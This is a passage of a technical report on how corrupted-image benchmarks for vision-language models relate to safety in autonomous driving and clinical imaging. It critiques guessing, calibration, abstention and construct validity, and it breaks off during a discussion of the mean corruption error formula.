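# What corrupted-image benchmarks show about deploying language-model-based driving and clinical systems

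## The systems, the tests and the inference between them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) names driving systems and diagnostic support among the safety-critical uses into which VLMs are moving. Dirty cameras, fog and patients moving during scans can all degrade images, so researchers test how VLMs perform on poor images. They add noise, blur, fog or darkness to an image, ask the model a written question about it, and measure, as a percentage, how many more answers are wrong than with the clean image. But a car needs a path to follow, and a clinician needs a finding, a report or advice, so it takes several steps of inference to draw conclusions about those outputs from the percentage.

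### How a picture becomes an answer or a path

Most VLMs have three parts, which Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes in detail. A vision encoder cuts the image into small squares, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each square into a list of numbers. Further layers adjust each list in the light of all the others, so that the numbers for a patch of red can also reflect whether it sits on a traffic light or on a jacket. A connecting component translates these lists, the visual tokens, into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the question and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With $v$ for the visual tokens and $q$ for the question, the probability of an answer $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is

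$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},v,q).$$

Damage to the image changes only $v$. The question stays the same, and so does what the language model learned in training about which answers usually follow which questions. Even when the image is black, some token is still the most probable, and the model outputs that it cannot tell only if training has made that the most likely continuation. A VLM can therefore answer a question about a chest X-ray fluently, and sometimes correctly, without the X-ray.

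A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the design to $a = H(F(x))$. The VLM backbone $F$ turns the inputs $x$ (camera images, an instruction, the car's own speed and sometimes laser scans) into an internal representation, which an action head $H$ converts into actions the car can execute. Some heads write the path as text, some calculate coordinates directly, some pick the best of several candidate paths, and some refine random noise into a path.

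NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for example, uses a default encoder that reduces a camera image of 448 by 280 pixels to 160 tokens. From the images of several cameras and the car's recent motion, the model writes short reasoning that links something in the scene to a driving decision, such as yielding to a pedestrian. It then predicts acceleration and curvature for 64 moments a tenth of a second apart, and equations of motion convert these into 64 waypoints covering a little over six seconds of driving. A separate decoder produces the final smooth path. The architecture alone does not guarantee that the path agrees with the reasoning, so NVIDIA trains the system specifically to make them agree.

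### Where the models sit in cars and clinics

In the research systems that Hu and colleagues survey, a language model may explain, advise or plan. An explaining model describes why the car slowed, for example, while a separate component produces the path. An advising model runs slowly in the background and outputs an intention such as "change lane", or a few coarse waypoints, which a faster planner turns into a detailed path. A planning model outputs the path or the steering commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers can also use a language model as a teacher during training and leave it out of the car. In that case, the teacher's corruption score applies to software that the car does not run.

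In this report, a clinical assistant is a system that reads medical images or records and gives a clinician or patient a finding, a report or advice. The simplest kind answers one question about one image, such as whether there is fluid around the lung. A report-drafting system writes the whole description, which a radiologist edits and signs. A triage system reorders the queue so that the radiologist opens a suspected brain bleed before a routine follow-up. A patient can also upload a scan to a general-purpose chatbot with no clinician involved. *Analysis of Blood Report Images Using General Purpose Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines a similar use, with pictures of laboratory reports instead of scans. A wrong answer about a blurred image has different consequences in each of these settings, mostly because different people, or nobody, check it.

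### Testing with damaged images

The method comes from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions at five strengths each to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition. A corruption is an artificial change to a test image at a set strength, and theirs covered noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. The classifier, which had not trained on these changes, had to name the object. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, measures average performance under common nuisances rather than the worst case an attacker could construct. VLM researchers adapted the method to visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers written questions about an image. Saxena and colleagues apply 42 corruptions at three strengths, plus seven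 on-or-off changes such as flipping the picture, and hold the question and the answer format fixed. DriveBench applies the idea to road scenes, and several medical benchmarks apply it to scans.

A score drop is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on corrupted ones, in percentage points. If a model answers 60 percent of the questions correctly with clean images and 55 percent with foggy ones, the drop is 5 points. Whether that is small depends on how much the image contributed to the clean score, which a text-only control measures by running the same test without the image. If the model scores 50 percent without the image, the clean image adds 10 points and fog removes half of that gain. Saxena and colleagues call the 10 points the visual gain, and they call the drop divided by the visual gain the relative corruption error.

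Accuracy also measures only the top answer. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may keep the same answer while its support for that answer weakens, and therefore compares the probabilities of all the options before and after corruption. This matters for any system with a fallback triggered by low confidence. Such a fallback depends on calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

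### Open-loop and closed-loop driving tests

Paths need a different kind of scoring. An open-loop test uses recorded footage, and the model's plan does not change what it sees next. The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the planned path and the path the human driver took:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t-p_t\rVert,$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the planned position at moment $t$ and $p_t$ the human's. Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, and they run on real camera images. But ADE treats one driver's choice as the right answer. A plan that waits behind a parked van may be several metres away from that of a human who went round it, and perfectly safe. A plan that follows the human to within 30 centimetres may clip a cyclist.

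In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the model's actions change the images it receives next. If the car drifts half a metre, the next image shows the road from half a metre to the side, a position perhaps no human driver in the training data was ever in. The error can then grow, or the model can correct it. An open-loop test cannot measure either outcome, because the recording continues as if the human were still driving. Guan and colleagues give this as the first reason the two kinds of test disagree. Recorded traffic also does not react to the car, and an open-loop score leaves out the controller that turns a path into steering, which affects closed-loop results.

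The PDM score (PDMS) rates a planned path from 0 to 100 by combining measures of collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The NAVSIM benchmark computes it from real recordings, but the other road users keep to their recorded movements whatever the car does. In closed-loop simulation they can react to the car, but the streets and drivers only approximate real ones.

### Four steps from a score to a harm

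Suppose a VLM loses ten points on foggy test images. Concluding that a car or a clinic using it will hurt more people takes four inferences: from the corrupted test images to real degradation, from the quiz answers to the output the system uses, from that output to the behaviour of the whole system, and from that behaviour to harm. Each inference can fail, so the score may exaggerate the danger or hide it. Even when each step is fairly reliable, the score can predict harm poorly. In a simple linear model where each stage depends only on the one before, correlations multiply, so four correlations of 0.7 give a correlation of $0.7^4$, or about 0.24, between score and harm.

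Degradation means real loss of image quality, such as sun glare, a dirty lens or patient movement in a scan. Corruptions resemble it to varying degrees. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern that an algorithm lays over the photograph, whereas real fog hides a distant lorry more than a near one and comes with wet tarmac, headlights and slower traffic. An MRI scanner gathers its data over time, so a patient's movement does not blur the picture evenly and can leave ghost copies of the anatomy across it. The radiographer may also repeat the scan. ImageNet-C also does not reflect how often each problem occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions weighted by how often they occur in the world, but their summary score averages all 15 types equally, so frosted-glass blur counts as much as fog.

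Corrupted-image benchmarks can also underestimate a model's robustness. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an argument that tests like ImageNet-C do this in many applications, because they assume the model has no prior knowledge of the corruption even when the same one keeps recurring. For example, a smear on a car's lens appears in frame after frame, and a system could in principle adapt to it.

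How well quiz answers indicate usable output is a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon, and construct validity as the degree to which the score is evidence about that phenomenon. Naming the colour of a traffic light is a different task from stopping at it. A VLA could misname a red light and still plan a stop because the car ahead is braking, or name it correctly and still plan a path through the junction. Guan and colleagues therefore want evidence that language improves the choice of path, and do not accept question-answering accuracy alone. In radiology, the question "Is there a collapsed lung?" already points to the finding. A model drafting a report has to mention the collapsed lung without that hint, and without reporting findings that are absent.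 *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) makes a related criticism of benchmarks built from licensing-exam questions and proposes checking them against real clinical data.

Radar, laser sensors, a monitor that rejects paths leaving the road, and a fallback planner that brakes may come between a model's output and what a car does. These can stop a bad plan made in fog, but Guan and colleagues warn that they can also mask a weak planner or cause abrupt braking themselves. In a car with driver assistance, the human driver may take over or may have stopped watching. Similarly, a radiologist with a blurred scan and a fluent draft report may discard the draft or sign it because it reads well.

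In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of assumptions. Task assumptions concern whether the exchanges in a benchmark resemble those in use, and researchers can check them by collecting real exchanges. Outcome assumptions concern what people do with the answers and what happens to patients. Testing these requires behavioural experiments or trials, because no benchmark can settle them, however good its questions. The paper is about text chat, but tests of image questions also leave out how a radiologist reacts to a draft report.

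Whether a model's bad behaviour does harm depends on circumstances it does not control. Braking half a second late hurts nobody on an empty road but may kill a child on a crossing. A driving system's operational design domain, the road and weather conditions in which it is meant to work, determines how often the model encounters fog and traffic. If the assistant and the radiologist both miss a small nodule on a blurred scan, the next scan may reveal it in time, or it may be a cancer that has spread by then. A false alarm also harms the patient if it leads to a biopsy.

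### Three claims a benchmark might support

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) state in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Someone might use a table of corruption scores to claim that a weakness exists, that one model is safer than another, or that a system is fit to deploy.

Showing that a weakness exists requires the least evidence. The model has to answer enough questions correctly with the clean image and wrongly with the corrupted one to rule out chance, and a text-only control is needed to establish that the image mattered. None of the four steps has to hold if the claim covers only this model and these images. Engineers can use such a finding to choose which conditions to test next in the car or on the scanner.

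A claim that one model is safer than another holds only if the ranking stays the same through all four steps. The ranking can be ambiguous even on the test. Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent under blur and model B's falls from 70 to 68. B has the smaller drop, but A is still right more often, and neither measure accounts for how serious the mistakes are. Hendrycks and Dietterich separated accuracy under corruption from the drop in accuracy in 2019, though their abstract presents ImageNet-C as showing which classifiers are "preferable in safety-critical applications". To show that one model is safer, researchers would have to put both in the same car or the same reading room, with the same monitors and users, and measure outcomes precisely enough to tell the models apart. The absolute numbers could be somewhat wrong as long as the order was right.

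Fitness to deploy is an absolute claim about a whole system in a stated setting, so outperforming another system does not establish it. The evidence has to cover failure rates within the operational design domain (or the clinic's actual mix of patients and machines), how monitors and people respond to failures, and how the harm compares with harm without the system. Rare failures take many tests to measure. A model that answers 1,000 independent questions without a mistake could still, at 95 percent confidence, have an error rate of about three in 1,000, even before any of the four steps is taken into account. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against using benchmark results alone as safety assurance.

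According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity, and the evidence required depends on how severe the errors are, who they affect, whether they are reversible and what the alternatives are. In the same paper, the provider supplies evidence of the system's capabilities and known limits, and the organisation that deploys it has to justify its local use. A hospital with older scanners than those in the test, or an operator moving its cars to a foggier city, would therefore have to produce some of the evidence itself.

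## Driving questions asked about corrupted camera images

Much of the research on driving questions and poor images starts from DriveBench. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built it for *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* using 200 moments from DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about nuScenes. nuScenes is a collection of city drives recorded with six cameras around the car. DriveBench's 1,261 questions fall into four tasks. Perception questions are mostly about what a nearby object is doing, prediction questions about where it will go, planning questions about what the car should do, and behaviour questions about how the car will steer and how fast it will go.

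Xie and colleagues then made 15 corrupted versions of every image. Five imitate weather and light (brightness, darkness, fog, snow and rain), two imitate a wet or partly blocked lens, three a failing sensor, two motion blur, and three faults in data transmission. Some are mild, while "camera crash" replaces whole views with black frames. The clean images and a text-only control, in which every view is black, bring the number of settings to 17. The benchmark has 19,200 frames (200 moments × six cameras × 16 versions of each image) and 20,498 question-answer pairs, but these all come from only 200 road scenes. Accuracy on the 200 behaviour questions therefore has a margin of six or seven percentage points either way from sampling alone.

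The 12 models were GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models, and two that their developers had fine-tuned on driving data. Earlier research had exposed weaknesses in open-loop planning tests, so Xie and colleagues tested whether a VLM's explanations of driving decisions rest on what the cameras show, rather than asking the models to plan a path.

### Scores with a clean image, a corrupted one and none

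Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, graded each answer from 0 to 100 for correctness, coherence and how well the explanation matched the answer. The table shows the grades five models received, in the form clean / corrupted / text-only. The corrupted grade is an average over the 15 corruptions.

| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4 / 35.3 / 36.5 | 51.3 / 49.9 / 49.1 | 75.8 / 75.4 / 73.2 | 45.4 / 44.3 / 50.0 |
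| Qwen2-VL 7B | 29.0 / 27.9 / 35.2 | 37.9 / 39.6 / 37.8 | 57.0 / 54.8 / 41.7 | 49.1 / 47.7 / 54.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 30.1 / 26.9 / 17.7 | 49.4 / 43.5 / 5.6 | 61.3 / 63.1 / 53.4 | 51.3 / 49.8 / 39.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24.2 / 19.6 / 13.9 | 35.1 / 35.9 / 28.4 | 45.3 / 44.4 / 27.6 | 48.2 / 39.4 / 11.9 |
| DriveLM 7B (fine-tuned) | 16.9 / 16.0 / 8.8 | 44.3 / 39.7 / 4.7 | 68.7 / 67.6 / 65.2 | 42.8 / 40.4 / 27.8 |

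Corrupting the images barely changes most of these grades. Xie and colleagues' central finding is that removing the image often barely changes them either, and that the answers still read as if the model had seen the road. They describe this as a pattern across tasks and models. It fits GPT-4o very well but several other models badly. Qwen2-VL 72B's prediction grade, for example, falls from 49.4 to 5.6 without the image. A low grade without the image could even be a good sign if the model declined to answer, but the grades do not distinguish a refusal from a bad guess.

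A model can earn marks for naming objects that aren't visible in the image. In one example, a water-splash corruption obscured a scene containing a red light and a cyclist. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT listed traffic lights and pedestrians among the important objects, although Xie and colleagues judge that neither was visible in the images. City junctions usually have both, so the models could have guessed them. The grader gave the two answers 60 and 58 out of 100.

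The score from the grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo, can change with the information it receives. In one example, it gave the same answer 86 when it had only the rubric and the correct answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well. That 26-point spread is larger than any average change from clean to corrupted images in the main results.

Plain accuracy on the multiple-choice questions avoids this problem. On the perception questions, which have three options, GPT-4o scored 59.0 percent with clean images and 59.5 percent with black ones. LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 50.0 percent on both, while Qwen2-VL 72B fell from 60.0 to 23.5 percent. The wording of the questions helps a model answer when the image is black, because it names a camera and a pixel position. For example, an object near the centre of the front view is probably a vehicle and probably going straight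 ahead.

People scored 93.3 percent on perception questions about clean images, and their accuracy dropped sharply when the images were corrupted. The corruptions therefore hide information that people need, so mild damage does not explain why the models' scores stayed steady.

On the four-option behaviour questions, GPT-4o scored 25.5 percent with clean images and 24.0 percent with no images, while random guessing would score 25 percent. Since GPT-4o did no better than chance even with clean images, its flat score under fog can't be used to judge its robustness to fog.

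Xie and colleagues' choice of questions raises another doubt. They removed questions that depended on several frames, faint turn signals or overlapping vehicles, and favoured those that GPT-4o answered correctly, reasoning that a correct answer showed the image contained enough information. They also kept some that GPT-4o got wrong but people got right. But GPT-4o does as well on the perception questions when the images are black, so its correct answers are weak evidence that a question needs the image. This selection probably also removed many of the faint cues that fog or blur would erase first.

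### What guessing does to a score drop

A simple model shows how much guessing can hide. Suppose that a VLM reads the answer from the image on a share $g$ of the questions, and is then always right, and that on the rest it guesses with a hit rate of $b$. Its accuracy is

$$A = g + (1-g)\,b,$$

so a fall of $\Delta g$ in what it can see lowers accuracy by only $(1-b)\,\Delta g$.

Suppose corruption is severe enough to halve $g$, the share of questions a model answers correctly from the image, from 0.6 to 0.3. In DriveLM's original data, "Going Straight" is the correct answer to 78.6 percent of the behaviour questions, so a model that guesses this on the remaining questions has $b = 0.786$. Its accuracy falls from 91.4 to 85.0 percent, or 6.4 points. With four equally common answers, $b$ would be 0.25 and accuracy would fall from 70.0 to 47.5 percent, or 22.5 points. Someone comparing the two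 drops might conclude that the first model was more than three times as robust, although $g$ halved in both cases.

Xie and colleagues knew about the 78.6 percent and resampled the questions to balance the answers, so the smaller drop applies to the source data, not to DriveBench. The resampling seems to have worked only partly. They found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going ahead" regardless of the corruption, and its 13B version scored 50.0 percent on perception questions both with and without images. If the 13B version always gave that answer, about half of the correct answers are still "Going ahead". With $b = 0.5$, halving $g$ from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the score by 15 points.

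The text-only control corrects for this in principle. In the guessing model, text-only accuracy is $b$ and the visual gain is $g(1-b)$. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the visual gain, as Saxena and colleagues do in their relative corruption error, gives $\Delta g / g$, which is 0.5 in both examples. The control is older than driving VLMs. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) traces the problem to a 2017 study by Goyal and others, who found that models trained on an early VQA dataset could answer correctly from the question alone.

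Real models don't meet these assumptions, though. Phi-3's accuracy on the perception questions falls from 54.5 percent to 17.5 percent when the images are black. That is about half of what random choice would give, perhaps because Phi-3 often declines to pick an option. If so, its text-only score understates how often it guesses correctly when it has a foggy image and does pick an option, which makes the visual gain too large. GPT-4o's gain on perception is slightly negative, so the ratio is meaningless. Equal totals don't prove that GPT-4o ignored the images either, since it may have answered different questions correctly in the two runs. Checking this requires comparing the runs question by question.

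The guessing rate can also change with the weather. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. All six were more accurate on night scenes than on clear daytime ones. Moondream 2B scored 80.2 percent at night and 36.6 percent on clear days, probably because "yes" is more often correct at night and Moondream says yes too often, rather than because it sees better in the dark. It was right on 76.0 percent of the questions whose answer was yes and 46.5 percent of those whose answer was no.

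Gangisetty and colleagues also turned clear scenes into foggy, rainy and snowy ones and counted how often the answer changed. On average it changed in 29.2 percent of pairs, ranging from 13.4 percent for Moondream to 39.3 percent for PaliGemma 3B. They treat more change as better, because weather should alter driving decisions, whereas corruption benchmarks usually treat it as worse. A count of changes can't support either reading, because it mixes changes that should happen with changes that shouldn't. Fog, for example, should change the answer about headlights but not the answer about whether a traffic light is red. Judging the models requires checking whether each changed answer became right or wrong.

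### Whether models report that the image is bad

Building a safe system would be much easier if a model that answered wrongly in fog also reported that it could not see. Xie and colleagues found that models mention corruption mainly when the question mentions it. When they wrote the corruption into the question, for example by asking about important objects on a snowy day, accuracy usually fell. GPT-4o lost 13.0 points in the dark and 14.3 under heavy video compression, and LLaVA-NeXT lost 37.0 points under water splash. Some answers to these questions did state that the image did not allow a judgement.

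They take this as a sign that the models had some awareness of the corruption all along. The experiment cannot quite establish that, because the word "snow" may make a model hedge even if it detects none. Their other experiment tested detection more directly by asking models to name the corruption. Qwen2-VL 7B was right on 76.7 percent of weather cases and GPT-4o on 57.2 percent, but GPT-4o was right on only 29.3 percent of cases with a wet or blocked lens. LLaVA-1.5 7B correctly named 71.3 percent of motion blur cases and 10.2 percent of transmission faults. It kept answering "Going ahead" with both types of corruption, so detecting a fault did not change its answers about traffic.

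Results from the RoboSense Challenge, a 2025 competition built on DriveBench, are consistent with this. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team scored 100 percent on the corruption questions in the final phase and 60.4 percent overall, while the runner-up scored 99.0 and 56.8 percent. Both teams were much better at naming the fault than at the task as a whole. The organisers credit the teams with substantial gains in robustness, but the two phases used different test sets, so the difference between a team's scores in the two phases does not measure a drop in performance.

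The fourth-placed entry shows why such claims need caution. Yu, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, report 96 percent accuracy "under severe visual corruption". Their final system also received the nuScenes annotations as text, such as a stopped car about 28 metres ahead, and an instruction to treat the listed objects as the only ones in the scene. A car driving in fog would not have these annotations. They probably do not explain the corruption score, which was already 100 percent when the prompt added only the car's own speed and heading. A more likely explanation is that the questions behind that score ask which corruption is present. Yu and colleagues also noticed that the grader gave longer answers higher scores, and their prompt asked for long answers.

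### Confidence under glare, fog, blur and a blocked lens

A fallback triggered by low confidence would not require asking the model about the image. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether confidence is reliable enough to trigger one. They ran five models of at most 10 billion parameters on four sets of driving questions, with clean images and with glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion. One model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, is a vision-language-action model (VLA) that can also answer questions in text. They tested only its text answers, not its planned paths.

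Two of their measures need explaining. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

AUROC, given here in percent, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 is no better than chance. Mammen and colleagues rank answers with a score that combines the spread of the model's probabilities with a measure of how much the relevant image regions contributed. ECE and AUROC can disagree. A model that is right 40 percent of the time and gives 40 percent confidence to every answer has a perfect ECE but an AUROC of 50, so a fallback could not use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

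Corruption had the largest effect on NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of 1,117 questions about which objects are present, how many there are and how they relate. The table shows accuracy in percent, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 (67.0) | 29.5 (60.0) | 40.6 (61.9) | 41.5 (61.8) | 40.9 (65.4) |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 (63.5) | 29.8 (55.1) | 35.2 (59.3) | 34.6 (57.8) | 36.3 (62.4) |
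| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 (64.7) | 37.2 (52.1) | 42.3 (64.2) | 39.8 (60.1) | 44.7 (60.2) |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 (61.6) | 36.4 (54.9) | 37.7 (59.7) | 36.3 (58.3) | 37.2 (59.3) |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 (51.7) | 45.1 (55.2) | 47.4 (52.3) | 44.2 (54.3) | 43.6 (60.5) |

Alpamayo-1.5 scored 50.0 percent on clean images and between 43.6 and 47.4 percent on corrupted ones. Each score has a sampling margin of about three points, so the drop under fog could be due to chance, but the drops under blur and occlusion are probably real. The model's AUROC was close to that of random guessing on clean images and rose under every corruption.

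By contrast, the accuracy of DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving questions, rose by one to two and a half points under every corruption, a change small enough to be due to chance. Its ECE also improved slightly, but its AUROC fell each time, from 61.6 to as low as 54.9. The model looks unharmed by glare in accuracy and average calibration, but its confidence is less useful for identifying wrong answers, which is all a fallback would use it for.

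Qwen3.5's results under glare are more alarming. Its accuracy fell from 42.1 to 29.5 percent and its ECE rose from 49.5 to 63.4. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. Average confidence would then have risen slightly, from about 92 percent with clean images to 93 percent with glare, even though the model lost almost a third of its correct answers.

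Corrupting the images barely changed scores on DrivingVQA, which draws on French driving theory tests. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 45.5 percent with clean images and between 44.3 and 45.5 percent with corrupted ones, and no model lost more than 2.2 points. Mammen and colleagues did not run the questions without images, so the small drops have at least two explanations: the models may cope well with the corruptions, or knowledge of traffic rules may be enough to answer many of the questions. The missing control matters much less for the glare results on NuScenes-QA-mini, because a model that loses 12.6 points when the image gets worse must have been using the image.

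The other two question sets add little evidence. Accuracy on STRIDE-QA, which asks for distances and headings, never exceeded 20 percent, so corruption could not lower it much. The last set has only 50 questions, so Qwen3.5's apparent gain under glare, from 42 to 50 percent, is four more correct answers.

Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that uses the model's own attention to enhance the relevant parts of the image before it answers. This raised Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy on DrivingVQA by 6.7 to 7.8 points on both clean and corrupted images, but made its confidence less reliable. The method usually added less than a second per question, but in the slowest case it added about three seconds, a long delay for a moving car.

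### Taking away the evidence a question needs

When an image is blurred, researchers can't be sure it still contains the answer to a question. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving image quality alone and withholding whole camera views or moments in time. Its benchmark, DriveAnswer, has 20,151 questions about nuScenes scenes, each in two versions. The strong version includes everything needed to answer, while the weak version lacks something necessary, so the correct response is to abstain. For example, a model needs several frames to tell whether a car is moving, and the weak version has only one. In about 60 percent of the audited weak versions, every object in the question was still visible. A human reviewer checked 120 pairs and agreed that the strong version was sufficient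 in 117 cases and that the weak version was insufficient in 117.

A model succeeds on a pair only if it answers the strong version correctly and abstains on the weak one. The best of five models without special training, Gemma-4-12B, answered 67.3 percent of the strong versions correctly and succeeded on 44.4 percent of pairs. It answered 30.4 percent of the weak versions when it should have abstained, compared with 70.6 percent for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Motion was Qwen3-VL-8B's best subject by ordinary accuracy. It correctly answered 83.2 percent of the strong questions about whether something was moving, but succeeded on only 1.1 percent of those pairs because it nearly always judged motion from a single still image when it should have abstained.

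Gemma abstained on 2,884 of 2,991 DriveAnswer questions when given no images. In DriveBench, by contrast, models answered fluently when given black images, though the two benchmarks tested different models and DriveAnswer explicitly offers abstention as a response. The Gemma result suggests that a total loss of vision is easier to handle than a scene that looks normal but lacks the one view needed to answer the question. A text-only control does not test that harder case.

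Fine-tuning reduced this failure. After Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on matched pairs from other scenes, its success rose from 44.4 to 81.2 percent of pairs, and it answered only 0.4 percent of the weak versions. Qwen3-VL-8B's success rose from 17.4 to 82.9 percent. However, the training and test scenes both come from nuScenes, and weak versions often contain fewer images, so a model might learn to abstain based on the number of images. Every image in DriveAnswer is sharp, so these results don't show whether the models would also abstain when fog or a dirty lens obscures the view.

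### How far the question scores reach

These studies provide good evidence that weaknesses exist. Glare lowered the scores of the three general-purpose models in the Mammen study by between 7 and 13 points on NuScenes-QA-mini, so a car that uses such a model should be tested against low sun. The glare was a bright round patch at a random place in the image, so the loss on a real road could be quite different. The studies establish equally well that the models tested were overconfident when images were poor and gave answers without evidence. Apart from GPT-4o and a few competition entries, those were mostly small open models. Gangisetty and colleagues tested models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, Mammen and colleagues tested models with 4 to 10 billion, and the largest model that Nguyen and colleagues tested, Gemma-4-12B, has 12 billion. Larger current models may behave differently.

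The scores are a much worse guide to which model is safer. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most accurate of the five models on NuScenes-QA-mini and the least accurate on DrivingVQA, with both clean and foggy images. Since the ranking changes this much between two sets of driving questions, there is little reason to expect either ranking to hold for actual driving.

These benchmarks do not measure how a car would behave. DriveAnswer comes closest, with a small extra set of questions about whether to proceed, slow down or stop, but it scores the answers against a fixed written policy and no vehicle moves. Abstaining is also easier on a benchmark question than in a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, where the system still has to brake, hold its lane or hand control to a person.

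## Medical questions and labels on corrupted images

Guessing distorts medical benchmarks too, much as it did in DriveBench, where GPT-4o scored as well with black images as with clean ones. The kind of model tested also matters. Some "medical vision-language models" can only label an image, for example as "pneumonia", and cannot hold a conversation or write a report. Others, such as GPT-5 and Google's MedGemma, are conversational, but the benchmarks mostly test them by multiple choice.

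### Models that match an image to a label

*MedMNIST-C* (2024) applied the ImageNet-C method to medicine, using 12 image collections from nine types of imaging and corruptions designed for each type. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, considered its images too low in resolution and built a second benchmark, MediMeta-C. It includes images of blood cells, mammograms, chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina. They applied the same seven corruptions to all five image types: Gaussian noise, impulse noise (stray wrong pixels), motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation. Each corruption has five strengths, which makes 175 corrupted test sets.

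All the models follow the design of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One encoder turns the image into a list of numbers $f_v$, another does the same for each candidate label $i$, and the model picks the label that lies closest:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_i \cos\bigl(f_v, f_t^{\,i}\bigr).$$

The labels for a chest X-ray are "normal", "bacteria" and "virus". The model cannot output a finding outside that list or indicate that the image is too dark to read.

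The five models that Imam and colleagues count as medical include the original CLIP, which was trained on general web images, and their own RobustMedCLIP. Other groups trained the remaining three on medical images and text. The table shows percent accuracy on clean images, then the average over all seven corruptions.

| Model | Blood cells | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Retinal photographs | OCT |
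|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 17.8 / 18.4 | 41.1 / 42.2 | 37.5 / 37.0 | 78.3 / 78.8 | 24.3 / 24.9 |
| MedCLIP | 13.8 / 12.8 | 54.0 / 57.2 | 41.0 / 38.7 | 54.1 / 51.9 | 36.7 / 29.3 |
| BioMedCLIP | 8.6 / 8.3 | 46.9 / 48.6 | 37.5 / 38.0 | 20.9 / 21.0 | 20.7 / 22.1 |
| UniMedCLIP | 11.6 / 14.7 | 39.6 / 39.6 | 37.5 / 38.6 | 78.9 / 78.7 | 24.7 / 25.0 |
| RobustMedCLIP | 80.1 / 42.7 | 60.7 / 60.6 | 60.9 / 50.8 | 79.4 / 71.6 | 67.7 / 48.2 |

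Most of the models scored close to chance even on clean images. Random choice among eight types of blood cell would be right 12.5 percent of the time, and BioMedCLIP was right 8.6 percent of the time. On the retinal photographs, BioMedCLIP scored 20.94 percent with clean images, and UniMedCLIP scored 79.06 percent under impulse noise. These add up to exactly 100, as they would if one model labeled every retina normal and the other labeled every retina abnormal. Corrupting the images would not lower the accuracy of a model that gave every image the same label. If both models did this, RobustMedCLIP's 79.38 percent on clean photographs is only two images out of 640 better than giving them all the more common label.

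The headline measure makes this hard to see. Imam and colleagues report mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a model's errors by CLIP's:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{100}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{CLIP}}_{s,c}},$$

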